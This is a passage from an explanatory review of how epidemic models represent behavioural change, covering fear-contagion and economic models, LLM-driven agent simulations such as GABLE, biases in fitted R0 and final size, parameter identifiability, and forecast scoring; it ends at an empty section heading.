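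The benefit of hiding depends on how long the agents hide. Fear lasted 800 time steps, while the average epidemic among hiders ended after 647, so in a typical run the agents that hid stayed hidden until the disease had gone. They did not cause a second wave by coming out too early. Epstein and colleagues did get second waves from an equation-based version of the model, in which people returned to circulation as cases fell.

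*Triple contagion* (Epstein, Hatna and Crodelle, 2021) again uses equations, and adds a contagious fear of vaccines. With an R0 of 2, the disease alone infects about 80% of the population. Contagious fear of the disease lowers this to about 66%, but splits the epidemic into two waves, the second larger than the first. Fear fades with time and when frightened people meet people who have recovered. After the first wave there are many recovered people to meet, so many susceptible people come out of hiding together while the virus is still circulating. Vaccination can undermine itself in a similar way. Uptake grows while more people fear the disease than fear the vaccine, but a successful campaign makes the disease rare, and fear of the vaccine may then become more common.

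Kitson and colleagues added contagious fear to EpiCast, a simulation of about 322 million Americans. Frightened agents may stay home or take precautions, such as wearing masks, that make them harder to infect. The team tried 25 combinations of these two responses. When fear spread only between people who met, all 25 produced a single wave, and a finer search found only two combinations that produced more. When local news outlets could also spread fear or calm, most combinations produced two waves.

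They argue that a second wave requires fear to spread faster than the virus and then fade faster too. Agents who withdraw stop passing on fear as well as infection, so fear that depends on meetings spreads slowly, but news still reaches people at home. In runs where every frightened agent withdrew, adding news outlets cut the share of the population infected from around 60% to a little over 40%. In some runs where agents relied more on precautions, adding the outlets raised the share, in one case from 7% to 19%, probably because they also told people when to stop worrying.

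### Infection weighed against company and income

Economists usually assume that people weigh the risk of infection against what they would give up to avoid it. In *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, by Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt, people can catch the virus while working or shopping, so they work and spend less as infections rise. This makes the epidemic smaller and the recession deeper. People still cut back less than would be best for everyone, because they ignore the risk they pose to others. In Flavio Toxvaerd's *Equilibrium Social Distancing*, people start keeping their distance when infections reach a critical level and stop once the population has herd immunity, which lowers the peak but prolongs the epidemic.

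The people in both models look ahead and anticipate the course of the epidemic, which few real people could do. Nemati Fard, Starnini and Tizzoni (2023), in *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks*, assumed instead that people expect current conditions to last. They gave each agent a level of social activity, a, between 0 (quarantine) and 1 (normal life). An agent enjoys its social life by an amount log(a) − a + 1, which is greatest at normal activity and drops ever more steeply as a approaches 0. Giving up a little more activity costs the agent 1/a − 1 per unit. The agent cuts back until this cost equals the expected harm it avoids, which gives

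a = 1 / (1 + cδpA)

Here c is the loss from an infection, δ is how much tomorrow counts compared with today, p is the daily chance that an infected contact passes on the virus at normal activity, and A is the combined activity of the agent's infected contacts.

Ines, an example agent, has 17 contacts. Each day she sets her activity according to what she knew the day before. Nemati Fard and colleagues set p at 0.017 and δ at 0.9. If c is 100, the highest value they studied, then cδp is 1.53. When c is above about 10, agents would rather give up nearly all social life than be ill for the same length of time.

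| Day | Infected contacts | Their combined activity | Ines's activity | Her chance of infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 40% | 1.3% |
| 5 to 11 | 3 | 2.0 | 25% | 0.8% a day |
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 57% | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Ines has about a 9% chance of catching the virus over the fortnight. If she and the same infected contacts had all behaved normally, her chance would have been 37%.

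Ines can do this because she knows which of her contacts are infected. If she knew only that 1% of the whole population had the virus, she would lower her activity to about 82%, whether everyone she knew was healthy or three of her friends were ill. Nemati Fard and colleagues compared the two situations in simulations of 100,000 people. Both kinds of knowledge lowered the peak by about the same amount. But when agents knew which of their contacts were infected and feared infection strongly, the epidemic almost died out, whereas knowing only the overall figure reduced the total number of infections by relatively little. People who know about the first few cases around them react at once, while the overall figure is still too low to worry anyone.

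This result probably overstates what local knowledge could do against COVID-19, because the agents learn of an infection immediately, while many real people passed on the coronavirus before they had symptoms or without ever having any. Nemati Fard and colleagues expect a delay in learning of infections to matter far more when people rely on local knowledge.

The team notes that if everyone mixes evenly, its rule becomes a fraction much like Capasso and Serio's from 1978. The economic reasoning therefore supplies a motive for an old formula more than it supplies a new prediction. The motive is also rather odd, because an agent in this model expects to catch the virus eventually and can only delay it. It keeps its distance solely because it cares less about future harm than about harm now. The team didn't fit the model to data, but suggests estimating c by asking people how many days they would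 isolate to avoid an infection.

### Beliefs, needs and opinions

The Health Belief Model is a psychological theory that American researchers developed in the 1950s to explain why so few people took up free tuberculosis screening. According to the theory, people take a precaution if they think they are likely to fall ill, think the illness would be serious, and expect the precaution's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. Later versions added that people must also feel confident they can carry it out. David Durham and Elizabeth Casman turned the theory into a rule for simulated agents in 2012 and used it to reproduce how many people wore masks in Hong Kong during the SARS epidemic of 2003.

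Surveys can supply agents' initial beliefs. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026) lists questions for this purpose, with answers on a scale from 1 to 6. They cover how likely people think they are to catch a respiratory virus in the next three months, how badly they think it would affect them, how confident they are that they could follow home quarantine, and how well they think quarantine works. Agents facing the same outbreak can then behave differently because of measured differences in their beliefs.

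People care about more than avoiding illness. A European group led by Frank Dignum of Umeå University built the ASSOCC simulation in 2020, giving each agent needs such as food, money, safety and company. At each step, the agent lists the places it could go, estimates how each would affect its needs, and picks the best. An agent that has stayed at home for a week may go out because it is lonely, even though the danger hasn't changed. In runs that compared isolating with ignoring the virus, agents were better off if they all isolated than if none did, but each could gain by ignoring the virus while the others isolated.

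*New simulation tool for covid-19 beats epidemiological models* (Skeidsvoll, 2021), a news item from Dignum's university, reports his claim that ASSOCC was more accurate than other models in every one of a large number of tests. A developer's summary of his own tests is weak evidence of accuracy. Forecasts that several teams make on the same dates and score by the same method would be much stronger evidence.

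In opinion models, attitudes to precautions change through conversation. In *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics* (Bondesan, Vecchio and colleagues, 2026), each agent has an opinion between −1 (precautions are pointless) and 1 (full support). When two agents meet, each moves part of the way towards the other, with some random variation. If they start at −0.4 and 0.8 and each moves a tenth of the way, they end at −0.28 and 0.68. Their average is still 0.2, so conversation alone cannot make the population as a whole more cautious. In this model, news about the epidemic shifts the average by drawing everyone towards 1 as infections rise and back towards −1 as they fall.

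Bondesan and colleagues fitted the model to the first three months of COVID-19 in Italy. The perceived risk they inferred followed the burden of disease and accounted for changes that a modeller would otherwise have attributed to an unexplained shift in the transmission rate.

Models of fear, belief and opinion assume that what people think determines what they do. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025), in *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, tested this assumption with a large survey of Facebook users in nine Italian regions between May 2021 and June 2022. In Lombardy, the share of people worried about catching COVID-19 had a correlation of 0.62 with the share wearing masks in public. The number of people who had received news from various sources had weaker correlations, from about 0 to 0.6 depending on the region and the source. Mask rules also changed during that period, so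 some of the correlation with worry may reflect the law. Attitudes are probably a usable first approximation to behaviour, but data on behaviour itself are better when a modeller has them.

*Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent-based model of COVID-19 and influenza whose behavioural rules draw on eight rounds of a representative American survey between 2016 and 2024. One round can cost tens of thousands of dollars, which rules out surveys as frequent as an up-to-date epidemic model would need. A survey also provides data only on the situations its questions cover.

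### What individual detail adds and what it costs

A single response function describes only average behaviour, and the same average can produce very different epidemics. For example, R0 might be 2.4 and people might reduce their social activity to 40% of normal on average. If everyone makes the same cut, each person goes out 40% as much and meets 40% as many people when out, so R falls to 2.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.4, and the epidemic collapses. If instead 60% of people stay at home completely while the other 40% carry on as before, those who go out still meet 40% of their usual contacts, so R is 2.4 × 0.4, or about 1, and the epidemic barely shrinks.

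The second case is more realistic for nurses, warehouse workers and anyone else who cannot work from home. An agent-based model can give these people jobs, households and a rule that sends them to work however frightened they are. It can also make older agents more cautious than younger ones, and let people copy their friends or react to a sick neighbour before the national figures change. Nemati Fard and colleagues' simulations and EpiCast both suggest that where people get their information can change the size of an epidemic or the number of waves.

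Modelling behaviour this way requires many assumptions. In EpiCast, a news outlet starts to spread fear when enough of its own employees are afraid, and starts to reassure people when local infections fall below a set fraction of their level when it began spreading fear. Kitson and colleagues used the industry data already in the synthetic population to place an outlet wherever at least one agent worked in publishing or broadcasting, although the official code for publishing also covers software companies. These rules are reasonable for getting a simulation running, but nobody has measured whether newsrooms behave like this. When fear spread only by contact, a change of 0.05 in one behavioural setting could decide whether the country had one wave or two, and no survey measures such settings that precisely.

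More parameters also make it easier for a model to match a death curve even when its assumptions are wrong. Proverbio and colleagues add that agent-based models need huge amounts of detailed data, and that researchers can usually explore them only by running them repeatedly. Someone forecasting national deaths may reasonably use one response function and keep simulated individuals for questions about particular groups.

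### Language models as the decision rule

Modellers can use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead of writing the rule by hand. In 2023, Ross Williams and colleagues at Virginia Tech gave 100 simulated residents of an invented town names, ages and personalities, and had ChatGPT decide each day whether each of them would go out or stay at home. When the prompt included the agents' symptoms and news of rising cases, sick agents isolated and healthy ones became more cautious. The epidemic had a lower peak, followed by further waves. The team had no real epidemic to compare these results with.

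*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a real epidemic. Its system, GABLE, starts with diaries in which 650 people in France listed everyone they met on an ordinary weekday before the pandemic. For each week of the epidemic, a language model receives one person's age and diary, the restrictions in force, how long they have lasted, and recent epidemic figures. It then selects the contacts that would still take place.

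One diary lists eight contacts for a 45-year-old: two at home, two at work, two in shops or other public places, one on public transport and one during a leisure activity. The prompt for a week in November 2020 includes 303,116 new cases, 4,794 deaths and the closure of all but essential workplaces. The language model has to infer the person's type of job and whether it can be done from home, then decide whether each of the eight meetings goes ahead.

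GABLE combines the answers into a table of how often people in four age groups meet each other, after removing school contacts during holidays and making sure that people still see those they live with. This table goes into a conventional compartmental model that divides the population by age and includes random variation. The language model simulates what people do but not infection, so none of the 650 diarists is ever infected. For forecasts, the compartmental model projects hospital admissions, and the language model uses the projection to generate the next week's contacts, which go back into the compartmental model.

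Mao and colleagues tried three small language models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini. With all three, contacts fell from a normal level of 12.7 a day to between 3.2 and 3.7 during the first lockdown, close to the 3.4 estimated from mobility data. The models' results varied more in the second lockdown, with averages from 4.0 to 5.8, and differed on which age groups were meeting. When the team used the contacts to reconstruct past hospital admissions by age, the language models were not consistently more accurate than the mobility data.

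GABLE did much better at forecasting. Mao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to make four-week forecasts of hospital admissions, starting from each of 13 successive weeks between September and December 2020, as France's second wave rose and fell. They graded the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which is higher when forecasts miss the outcome or give ranges that are too wide, so lower scores are better.

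| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GABLE | 1,298 |
| Same epidemic model with contacts from mobility data | 2,443 |
| Three statistical methods | 3,047 to 4,148 |

GABLE only matched the best statistical method at one week ahead, but it beat every other method from two to four weeks, when its score was about half that of the mobility version (lower is better). The outcome fell within GABLE's 95% ranges 96% of the time, compared with 71% to 83% for the other methods.

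The mobility version was at a serious disadvantage, however. Mao and colleagues had no future mobility data, so they held its contacts at their latest level for all four weeks, while GABLE's contacts could change as projected admissions rose or fell. GABLE also used the school calendar to remove school contacts during the autumn and Christmas holidays, both of which fell within the forecast period. A fairer comparison would have been with the same epidemic model, using the same calendar and a simple response function fitted to earlier admissions. Without that comparison, the scores are good evidence that letting contacts change improves forecasts, but not that doing so requires a language model.

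GABLE's largest errors came just before the second lockdown. It held current restrictions constant, so it projected too many contacts once the government tightened them. When Mao and colleagues supplied the real sequence of restrictions, the average error in admissions was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four weeks, when GABLE tended to predict too few admissions.

The language model is more clearly useful for comparing policies. At the end of November 2020, closing all schools would have been as strict, on a standard index of restrictions, as delaying the end of lockdown by a week. GABLE projected that closing the schools would cut contacts by 15.9% and that the delay would cut them by 2.9%. A model that used only the index would have projected the same effect for both. Nobody can check either projection, because France adopted neither policy.

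The number of questions required limits how many people this approach can simulate. Reconstructing 68 weeks for 650 people takes about 44,000 questions for each language model. Asking the same question for every agent in EpiCast would take 322 million questions a week.

### Whether the language model already knew

All three language models were trained on text written after 2020, which includes a great deal about how the French behaved during the pandemic. GPT-4o mini could have drawn on this when it "forecast" the autumn of 2020, even though Mao and colleagues gave it no later data. They left the dates and the name of the disease out of the prompt, but anyone who had lived through the pandemic would recognise it from the mentions of France, lockdowns, 33 weeks of restrictions and exact case counts.

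They tested for this by varying how much the prompt revealed. When they also removed the country and replaced the numbers with descriptions such as "a high level for the size of the population", the average score worsened from 1,298 to 1,380. When they named COVID-19 and gave the date, it improved to 1,241. Both changes are what one would expect if the language model were remembering, but they are only 6% and 4%, and the worst score is still far better than the mobility version's 2,443. Withholding exact figures that any forecaster would have had at the time may also explain some of the worsening.

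The test makes it unlikely that GABLE succeeded by recalling a particular week, but it doesn't rule out a more general kind of hindsight. Even the most heavily disguised prompt describes a feverish respiratory disease, closed workplaces and months of restrictions, a combination that fits only one recent pandemic. A language model could have learned that people in lockdown gave up most of their contacts and grew less careful over time, and could apply that knowledge without recognising that the prompt describes November 2020.

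The prompt also contains some of these lessons. Mao and colleagues tell the language model that people tire of restrictions after many weeks, that compliance is never perfect, and that people keep contacts they need for their income or to care for someone. These are behavioural mechanisms written in English instead of algebra, although Mao and colleagues present GABLE as a way to avoid specifying such mechanisms in advance. A forecaster in September 2020 would have known some of them from the first wave, but one in February 2020 would have had to guess.

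Newer and more capable language models would not solve this problem, because their training data contain at least as much about the pandemic. Mao and colleagues accept that GABLE still needs testing on a new epidemic. Researchers could settle whether the language model can predict behaviour or only reproduce what was in its training data by publishing forecasts, before the outcome is known, of an outbreak that began after the model's training ended.

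## What fitting to data reveals and conceals

Recorded deaths already reflect people's caution. When a modeller fits a model with constant contacts to them, a single transmission rate has to cover the weeks when people mixed freely and the weeks when they stayed at home, so it usually falls somewhere in between. In *Effects of adaptive protective behavior on the dynamics of sexually transmitted infections* (2015), a fixed-contact model fitted to a simulated epidemic with behaviour change gave an R0 of 1.03, when the true value was 1.2. The error can be much worse, as with the simulated epidemics in *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025), which rose briefly and then declined for a long time. Models without behaviour change averaged the two phases and put R0 at about 1. When the researchers ran these models again, they produced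 fewer than ten infections on average.

### Twenty American death curves

Pant and colleagues looked for the same bias in real data, using daily COVID-19 deaths from 1 March to 1 July 2020 in 19 American states and Washington, D.C. For each place, they fitted one model with constant transmission and three in which transmission falls as current deaths rise, using the exponential, rational and mixed formulas described earlier. They fixed the exposed stage at three days and the infectious stage at ten. They estimated the number of people infected at the start, the death rate among the infected, R0 and, in the behavioural models, the strength of the response.

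Their method, approximate Bayesian computation, works by trial and error. The modeller sets a plausible range for each unknown, draws a set of values at random, runs the model and keeps the set only if the simulated deaths are close to the real ones. Pant and colleagues kept 1,000 sets, altered them slightly, ran them again with a stricter limit on the error, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. The remaining sets show which values are compatible with the data. To compare two models, the team treated them as equally likely at the start and counted how often each produced an acceptable match. The ratio of these counts is the Bayes factor, and a value above 1 favours the behavioural model.

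All three behavioural models beat the constant one in at least 18 of the 20 places, both on error and on the Bayes factor. These are some of the results for the mixed formula, with the error as a share of the typical daily death count:

| Place | Error, constant contacts | Error, mixed formula | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 17% | 12% | 11,551 |
| Indiana | 30% | 9% | 126 |
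| Wisconsin | 50% | 24% | 105 |
| New Jersey | 21% | 12% | 3.7 |
| Iowa | 12% | 13% | 0.5 |
| New York | 17% | 18% | 0.02 |

In most places deaths rose sharply and then declined slowly. The constant model could not reproduce the slow decline.

Pant and colleagues accept that New Yorkers changed their behaviour a great deal. Yet deaths in New York rose and fell almost symmetrically, so a model with constant contacts fits them well. A good fit from such a model therefore does not prove that people kept their contacts constant.

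The set-up may also have counted against the behavioural model in New York. The formulas use the number of deaths, not deaths per head, and the team gave the response strength the same range, 0 to 0.05, everywhere. At 10 deaths a day, even the strongest response in that range leaves 40% of transmission. At 800 a day, roughly New York's toll in early April, any value above 0.002 removes more than 90% of it. Nearly the whole range then describes a state where almost all contact has stopped, and a Bayes factor penalises a model when most of its permitted values fit badly. The three highest Bayes factors belong to D.C., Rhode Island and New Mexico, three of the four least populous places in the study, which is what this explanation predicts. (Delaware and Iowa, also small, don't follow the pattern.)

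### Why R0 comes out too low and the final size too high

The constant model gave a lower R0 than the mixed model in all 20 places. The median difference was 1.26 and the largest was 2.67. The constant model also gave a larger final size in all 20, by a median of 2.96 percentage points, even though a less contagious virus would normally infect fewer people.

Both errors arise because the constant model has no behaviour change to slow transmission. A behavioural model can start with a transmission rate high enough to match the steep rise in deaths, and fear then slows the epidemic. In the constant model, a rate that high would also make deaths fall too quickly after the peak, so the best fit is a compromise with a lower rate. Only immunity can make deaths fall in the constant model, so it needs a large epidemic, with the full overshoot past the herd immunity threshold.

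Pant and colleagues also proved that, for a given R0, feedback can never enlarge the final size. In the final-size equation, R0 × A is the total risk to one person when a share A of the population is infected. If fear sometimes lowers the transmission rate and never raises it above its starting value, the total risk is at most R0 × A, which turns the equation into an upper limit:

A ≤ 1 − exp(−R0 × A).

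With an R0 of 2.4, a final size of 95% fails this test, because the right-hand side is only 90%. The largest value that passes is 88%, the final size without feedback. The proof works for any formula that only reduces transmission.

The theorem does not determine which fitted model gives the larger share of people infected, because the models' R0s are not equal. Suppose that the constant model gives an R0 of 2.4 and the behavioural model gives 3.66, which is 1.26 higher. Without feedback, 97% of people would be infected at an R0 of 3.66, so the theorem only limits the behavioural model's share to at most 97%, which is above the constant model's 88%. The behavioural model gave a lower share in all 20 places, but that result comes from the data and does not follow from the theorem.

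There is also a limit to how much behaviour can lower the final size. In the model in *Epidemics with Behavior* (2021), people choose how much to distance and stop as infections vanish, so the epidemic cannot end until the population reaches the herd immunity threshold. The same holds for Pant and colleagues' formulas, in which caution depends on current deaths. Fear mostly removes some of the overshoot beyond this threshold. With an R0 of 3.66 the threshold is 73%, so the final size with behaviour must lie between 73% and 97%, and a figure about three points below 88% is unsurprising.

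The gap can be much larger if people stay cautious. In *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz compared a plain SIR model with versions where people reduce their contacts in response to current or cumulative cases. The outbreaks started at almost the same speed, but those with behaviour change ended with far fewer cases.

The final sizes are unreliable as estimates of how many Americans caught the virus, because Pant and colleagues let the fatality rate range from about 0.001% to 9% of infections. A simulated state could therefore have a huge epidemic and few deaths. For example, if a state had 1,000 deaths per million people and 85% of its population had been infected, the fatality rate would be about 0.12%, far below the 0.9% in Report 9.

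To check that the biases came from the missing feedback and not from faulty death counts, the team used the behavioural models to generate artificial epidemics, with values fitted to Massachusetts and a little added noise. The constant model again underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew as the response became stronger. The behavioural model recovered the true values, as expected, because it had generated the data. The check therefore confirms the direction of the bias but does not show whether real people follow these formulas.

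### How strong the comparison is

The constant model is the behavioural model with its response set to zero, so the behavioural model's best fit can never be worse than the constant model's. Pant and colleagues acknowledge this. The behavioural model's better fit in 18 of 20 cases is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and the consistent gap between the two models' R0 values is more informative.

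The team left out 31 of the 51 places it considered. Some had too few deaths, with a total below 50 or a peak below 10 a day. In others, deaths peaked within three weeks of 1 July or still averaged more than 40% of their peak in the last two weeks. Colorado had a reporting glitch. The December 2025 preprint used 30 places and found the behavioural models ahead in at least 28, so the main result does not depend on the final selection. Leaving out places where deaths had levelled off may have hurt the behavioural models, which produce plateaus easily. Leaving out places with few deaths probably helped them, because many Americans stayed at home when their own county had hardly any cases, and a formula driven by local deaths cannot explain that.

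Pant and colleagues suggest that an R0 estimated too low could delay early action. This is the weakest part of their argument, because their estimates use deaths up to July, and the bias appears once the data include the period when people were cautious. A government deciding what to do in March has data mainly from before then, when a constant rate is nearly correct.

Comparing a behavioural model only with one that holds transmission constant is also a weak test, since Flaxman and colleagues' model of Europe and Knock and colleagues' model of England both let transmission change with government policy. *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* (2022) reports a stronger test on an outbreak with 316 cases. A behavioural model, a model with an intervention and a model whose transmission rate could vary freely all estimated an initial R0 of around 2, so the bias in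 R0 largely disappeared once transmission could change. The models still differed when the researchers simulated the outbreak from the fitted values. The best behavioural version predicted 235 cases on average, the intervention model 116, and the freely varying model 471 with a very wide spread.

Adding behaviour to a model can improve its fit very little when the model already has good information about contacts. In *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines*, Li, Gozzi and Perra (2025) started with a model whose contacts followed Google's mobility data and an index of government restrictions, then added four versions of the idea that vaccination made people less careful. In three of the four regions they studied, this cut the error in weekly deaths by between 2% and 10%, which was generally too little to justify the extra complexity. They tested relaxation after vaccination,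 not fear of a new virus, so the result doesn't contradict Pant and colleagues. It does suggest that much of the 18-out-of-20 advantage comes from letting contacts change, whatever the cause.

### Several causes, one curve

The main technical objection to fitted behaviour is that factors other than behaviour also change the epidemic curve. If Rt falls from 1.2 to 0.9, people may have cut their contacts by a quarter, a quarter of those still susceptible may have become immune, or summer weather may have lowered transmission by a quarter. Changes in reporting can also make a growing epidemic appear to shrink. If infections grow by 20% a week while the share that tests detect falls by a quarter each week, recorded cases fall by 10% a week. A more contagious variant can hide growing caution by raising Rt.

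The pattern of contacts and uneven susceptibility also matter. *Epidemic modelling requires knowledge of the social network* (2024) describes scientists in a world where a few people have very many contacts. They could match the early cases with a model that assumes contacts are more evenly distributed, and then predict the wrong epidemic. They would discover the mistake only if nobody imposed new measures. Otherwise, they could easily attribute the gap between the prediction and the actual epidemic to the measures or to people's caution.

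A model is identifiable if data can determine a single set of values for its parameters. *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (Gallo, Frasca and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways this can fail. A model lacks structural identifiability if different parameter values produce exactly the same curve, so that even perfect data could not separate them. It lacks practical identifiability if the curves differ so little that ordinary noise hides the difference.

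The earlier weekly example of waves, in which deaths follow infections by three weeks, shows the practical kind. The comparison is between a population with response strength α = 0.3, as before, and one with α = 0.03, where people react a tenth as strongly to each death.

| Week | Deaths per million per day, α = 0.3 | Deaths per million per day, α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
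| 12 | 19 | 25 |
| 14 | 32 | 114 |
| 15 | 19 | 171 |

In week 10 the curves differ by 4%, and no real death count is accurate enough to show the difference, so a forecaster could fit either value of α almost perfectly. Five weeks later one population has nine times as many deaths a day as the other. The first wave kills about 880 people per million in the more responsive population and about 4,300 in the less responsive one.

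A good fit can also hide errors in unobserved quantities. In a model with symptomatic and asymptomatic infections, Gallo and colleagues changed the unknown parameters by 30% in the direction that least affected the observed curves. When 86% of new infections were asymptomatic, this barely changed the number of symptomatic people but greatly changed the number of asymptomatic people.

Such problems can also arise in models without behaviour change. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) found that in the plain SIR model, R0 and the final size are often poorly identified, while the initial growth rate and the timing and height of the peak are easier to estimate. R0 and final size are the two quantities in Pant and colleagues' main result.

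### Recovering a known response

Osi and Ghaffarzadegan tested how soon a modeller could learn from death data how people respond to deaths. They generated 100 artificial epidemics with SEIRb, the model in which perceived risk follows deaths with a lag. The epidemics had the same parameters but differed because of random disturbances to transmission, which represented things like weather and holidays. The researchers then treated three parameters as unknown: the initial transmission rate, the sensitivity to deaths and the time people take to perceive a change in risk. They tried to estimate these from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of deaths.

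The researchers recovered the transmission rate well from every period. With 60 days of data, their estimates of the two behavioural values were badly off, even though they were using the right model and perfect death counts. The estimates improved once the data covered a full wave, for perception delays from 20 to 200 days. A longer delay makes the first wave longer, so it also lengthens the wait for better estimates.

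They also fitted an ordinary SEIR model, and an SEIRb model that had data on contacts as well as deaths. Each fitted model then projected deaths for the next 365 days. The table compares the errors with those of SEIRb after 60 days of death data:

| Days of data | SEIRb, deaths only | SEIR, deaths only | SEIRb, deaths and contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | (reference) | 11% lower | 8% lower |
| 120 | 36% lower | 93% higher | 79% lower |
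| 365 | 82% lower | 36% lower | 82% lower |

With 60 days of data, SEIR, the wrong model, did slightly better than the right one because it had only one value to estimate and caution had not yet affected deaths much. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan worry that this early success could make modellers trust SEIR for too long. By day 120, its estimate of the transmission rate had moved away from the true value, and it could produce only a single late wave, while the artificial epidemics had several.

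The researchers could still recover the behavioural values reasonably well after adding seasons, fading immunity or a new variant, which partly answers the objection that these causes cannot be told apart. But the test conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew the correct form of the model, had exact counts, and hid only three values in the main experiments. When they hid more facts about the disease, they had trouble estimating even those facts from early data.

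Fits to real data have been less informative. *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues, 2026) fitted models to weekly confirmed cases in New York City from June to December 2020. It used a simpler version of approximate Bayesian computation, drawing 500,000 sets of parameter values for each model and keeping the 2,500 that fit best. In the behavioural models, contacts fall by half when the share of people infected reaches a certain level. After fitting, the plausible range for that level was almost as wide as before, and the delay in people's response could still have been anything from zero to four weeks.

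The clearest pattern was that sets with a more contagious virus also tended to have people reacting at a lower level of infection, and the two changes cancelled out. Suppose each case infects 1.5 others. R0 could be 1.5 with normal contacts, or 2.5 with contacts 40% below normal, and the case counts would be identical while the caution lasted. If contacts then returned to normal, four more rounds of infection would multiply cases by 5 under the first explanation and by 39 under the second.

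Osi and Ghaffarzadegan largely avoided this problem because their data began before people feared the virus, when its contagiousness can be estimated from how fast infections grow. They also knew how long people stay infectious. Barboza and colleagues used data that began in June, after the spring outbreak had already changed how New Yorkers behaved, and they had to estimate the recovery rate as well.

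Their attempts to improve the fit show that a better fit can mean little. Restarting a plain SIR model at the beginning of each of three waves, with nobody immune, cut its average error by 49%, even though people do not all lose their immunity when a new wave begins. Adding behaviour cut the error by another 23% but did not improve the score for the model's ranges. The fit improved again when the team assumed that people's response weakened from wave to wave. Without that assumption, the estimated probability that the response became less steep with each wave was 18%, compared with 17% if the order were random.

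### Data that would separate the explanations

A different kind of measurement helps more than further weeks of the same case counts. Gallo and colleagues proved that a model's parameters can never become harder to identify when one more variable is measured or when one of the parameters is learned from outside, such as the recovery rate from clinical studies. Other data can also help to distinguish between explanations for a falling curve. Antibody surveys show how many people have been infected, which limits how much of the fall immunity can explain. Testing records help to reveal changes in reporting, and genetic sequencing shows when a new variant arrives.

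Contacts are the obvious behaviour to measure. In week 10 of the example above, when the two death curves were 4% apart, people in the more responsive population had cut their contacts by 55% and people in the other by 11%. Even a small survey would detect that difference. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan found that small samples of contact data from the first wave improved their estimates considerably, though after 60 days the estimated behavioural values were still far from the true ones. Their contact data were also exact, unlike phone records.

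Matching several kinds of data at once leaves less room for errors to cancel out. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, describes a model that reproduces trends in deaths, mobility, pandemic fatigue and policy in eight countries. *Turbulent Epidemics* (2026) proposes using the variation in case numbers between places and over time, because different kinds of unevenness in a population affect it differently. A comparison with German COVID-19 cases suggested that such unevenness had limited the spread, but the method cannot yet quantify it.

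Researchers can also check the feedback without fitting an epidemic model. In *Characterizing population-level changes in human behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Urmi, Pant and colleagues used American surveys that asked people what precautions they took. Precautions declined gradually but increased when many people were dying. This is direct evidence that behaviour followed deaths. However, governments were also watching the death counts, so some of the increase may have come from people following new rules.

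## Whether behavioural feedback improves forecasts

A model that fits past deaths can still forecast future deaths badly, so several teams have tested behavioural feedback out of sample. They fitted models to data up to a certain date, ran them forward and compared the results with what happened next. Feedback improved forecasts most when the forecasts were for more than a month ahead and the alternative was a model with constant contacts. It made much less difference over two or three weeks. Hardly any of this evidence comes from agent-based models.

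### How to score a forecast

The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If a model predicts 100 deaths next week and 110 people die, the error is 10. A hospital manager also needs to know how bad things could get, so most forecasters add ranges, such as one that should contain the outcome 90% of the time.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the weighted interval score, the measure that Mao and colleagues used for GABLE. It starts from a score for each range. For a range from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α,

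interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the outcome).

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range. A 90% range has an α of 0.1, so each death outside it adds 20 points. The weighted interval score combines the absolute error of the central forecast with the interval scores of several ranges, usually 11. With a single range, it is

(½ × absolute error + α/2 × interval score) / 1.5.

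Suppose that two forecasters both expect 100 deaths. One gives a 90% range of 80 to 120, and the other gives 40 to 200.

| Deaths that occur | Absolute error | Weighted score, range 80 to 120 | Weighted score, range 40 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| 150 | 50 | 38 | 22 |

Lower scores are better, so the confident forecaster wins if about 100 people die and loses if 150 do.

A score of 38 means little by itself, because errors are smaller when few people are dying. Researchers therefore divide a model's score by that of a "no change" baseline, which predicts that deaths will stay at last week's level. The baseline's prediction ranges depend on how much deaths have varied from week to week in the past. A relative score of 0.6 means 40% less error than the baseline, and a score above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline. To compare models fairly when some skipped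 weeks, researchers score each pair only on the dates both covered, as *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes.

Forecasts made afterwards tend to look better than those made at the time. For example, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its records on 24 November 2020, so anyone who tests a model on that month today has information that forecasters lacked in mid-November. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by publishing its scoring rules in advance and collecting forecasts from 13 teams every week.

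### What the American forecast hub shows

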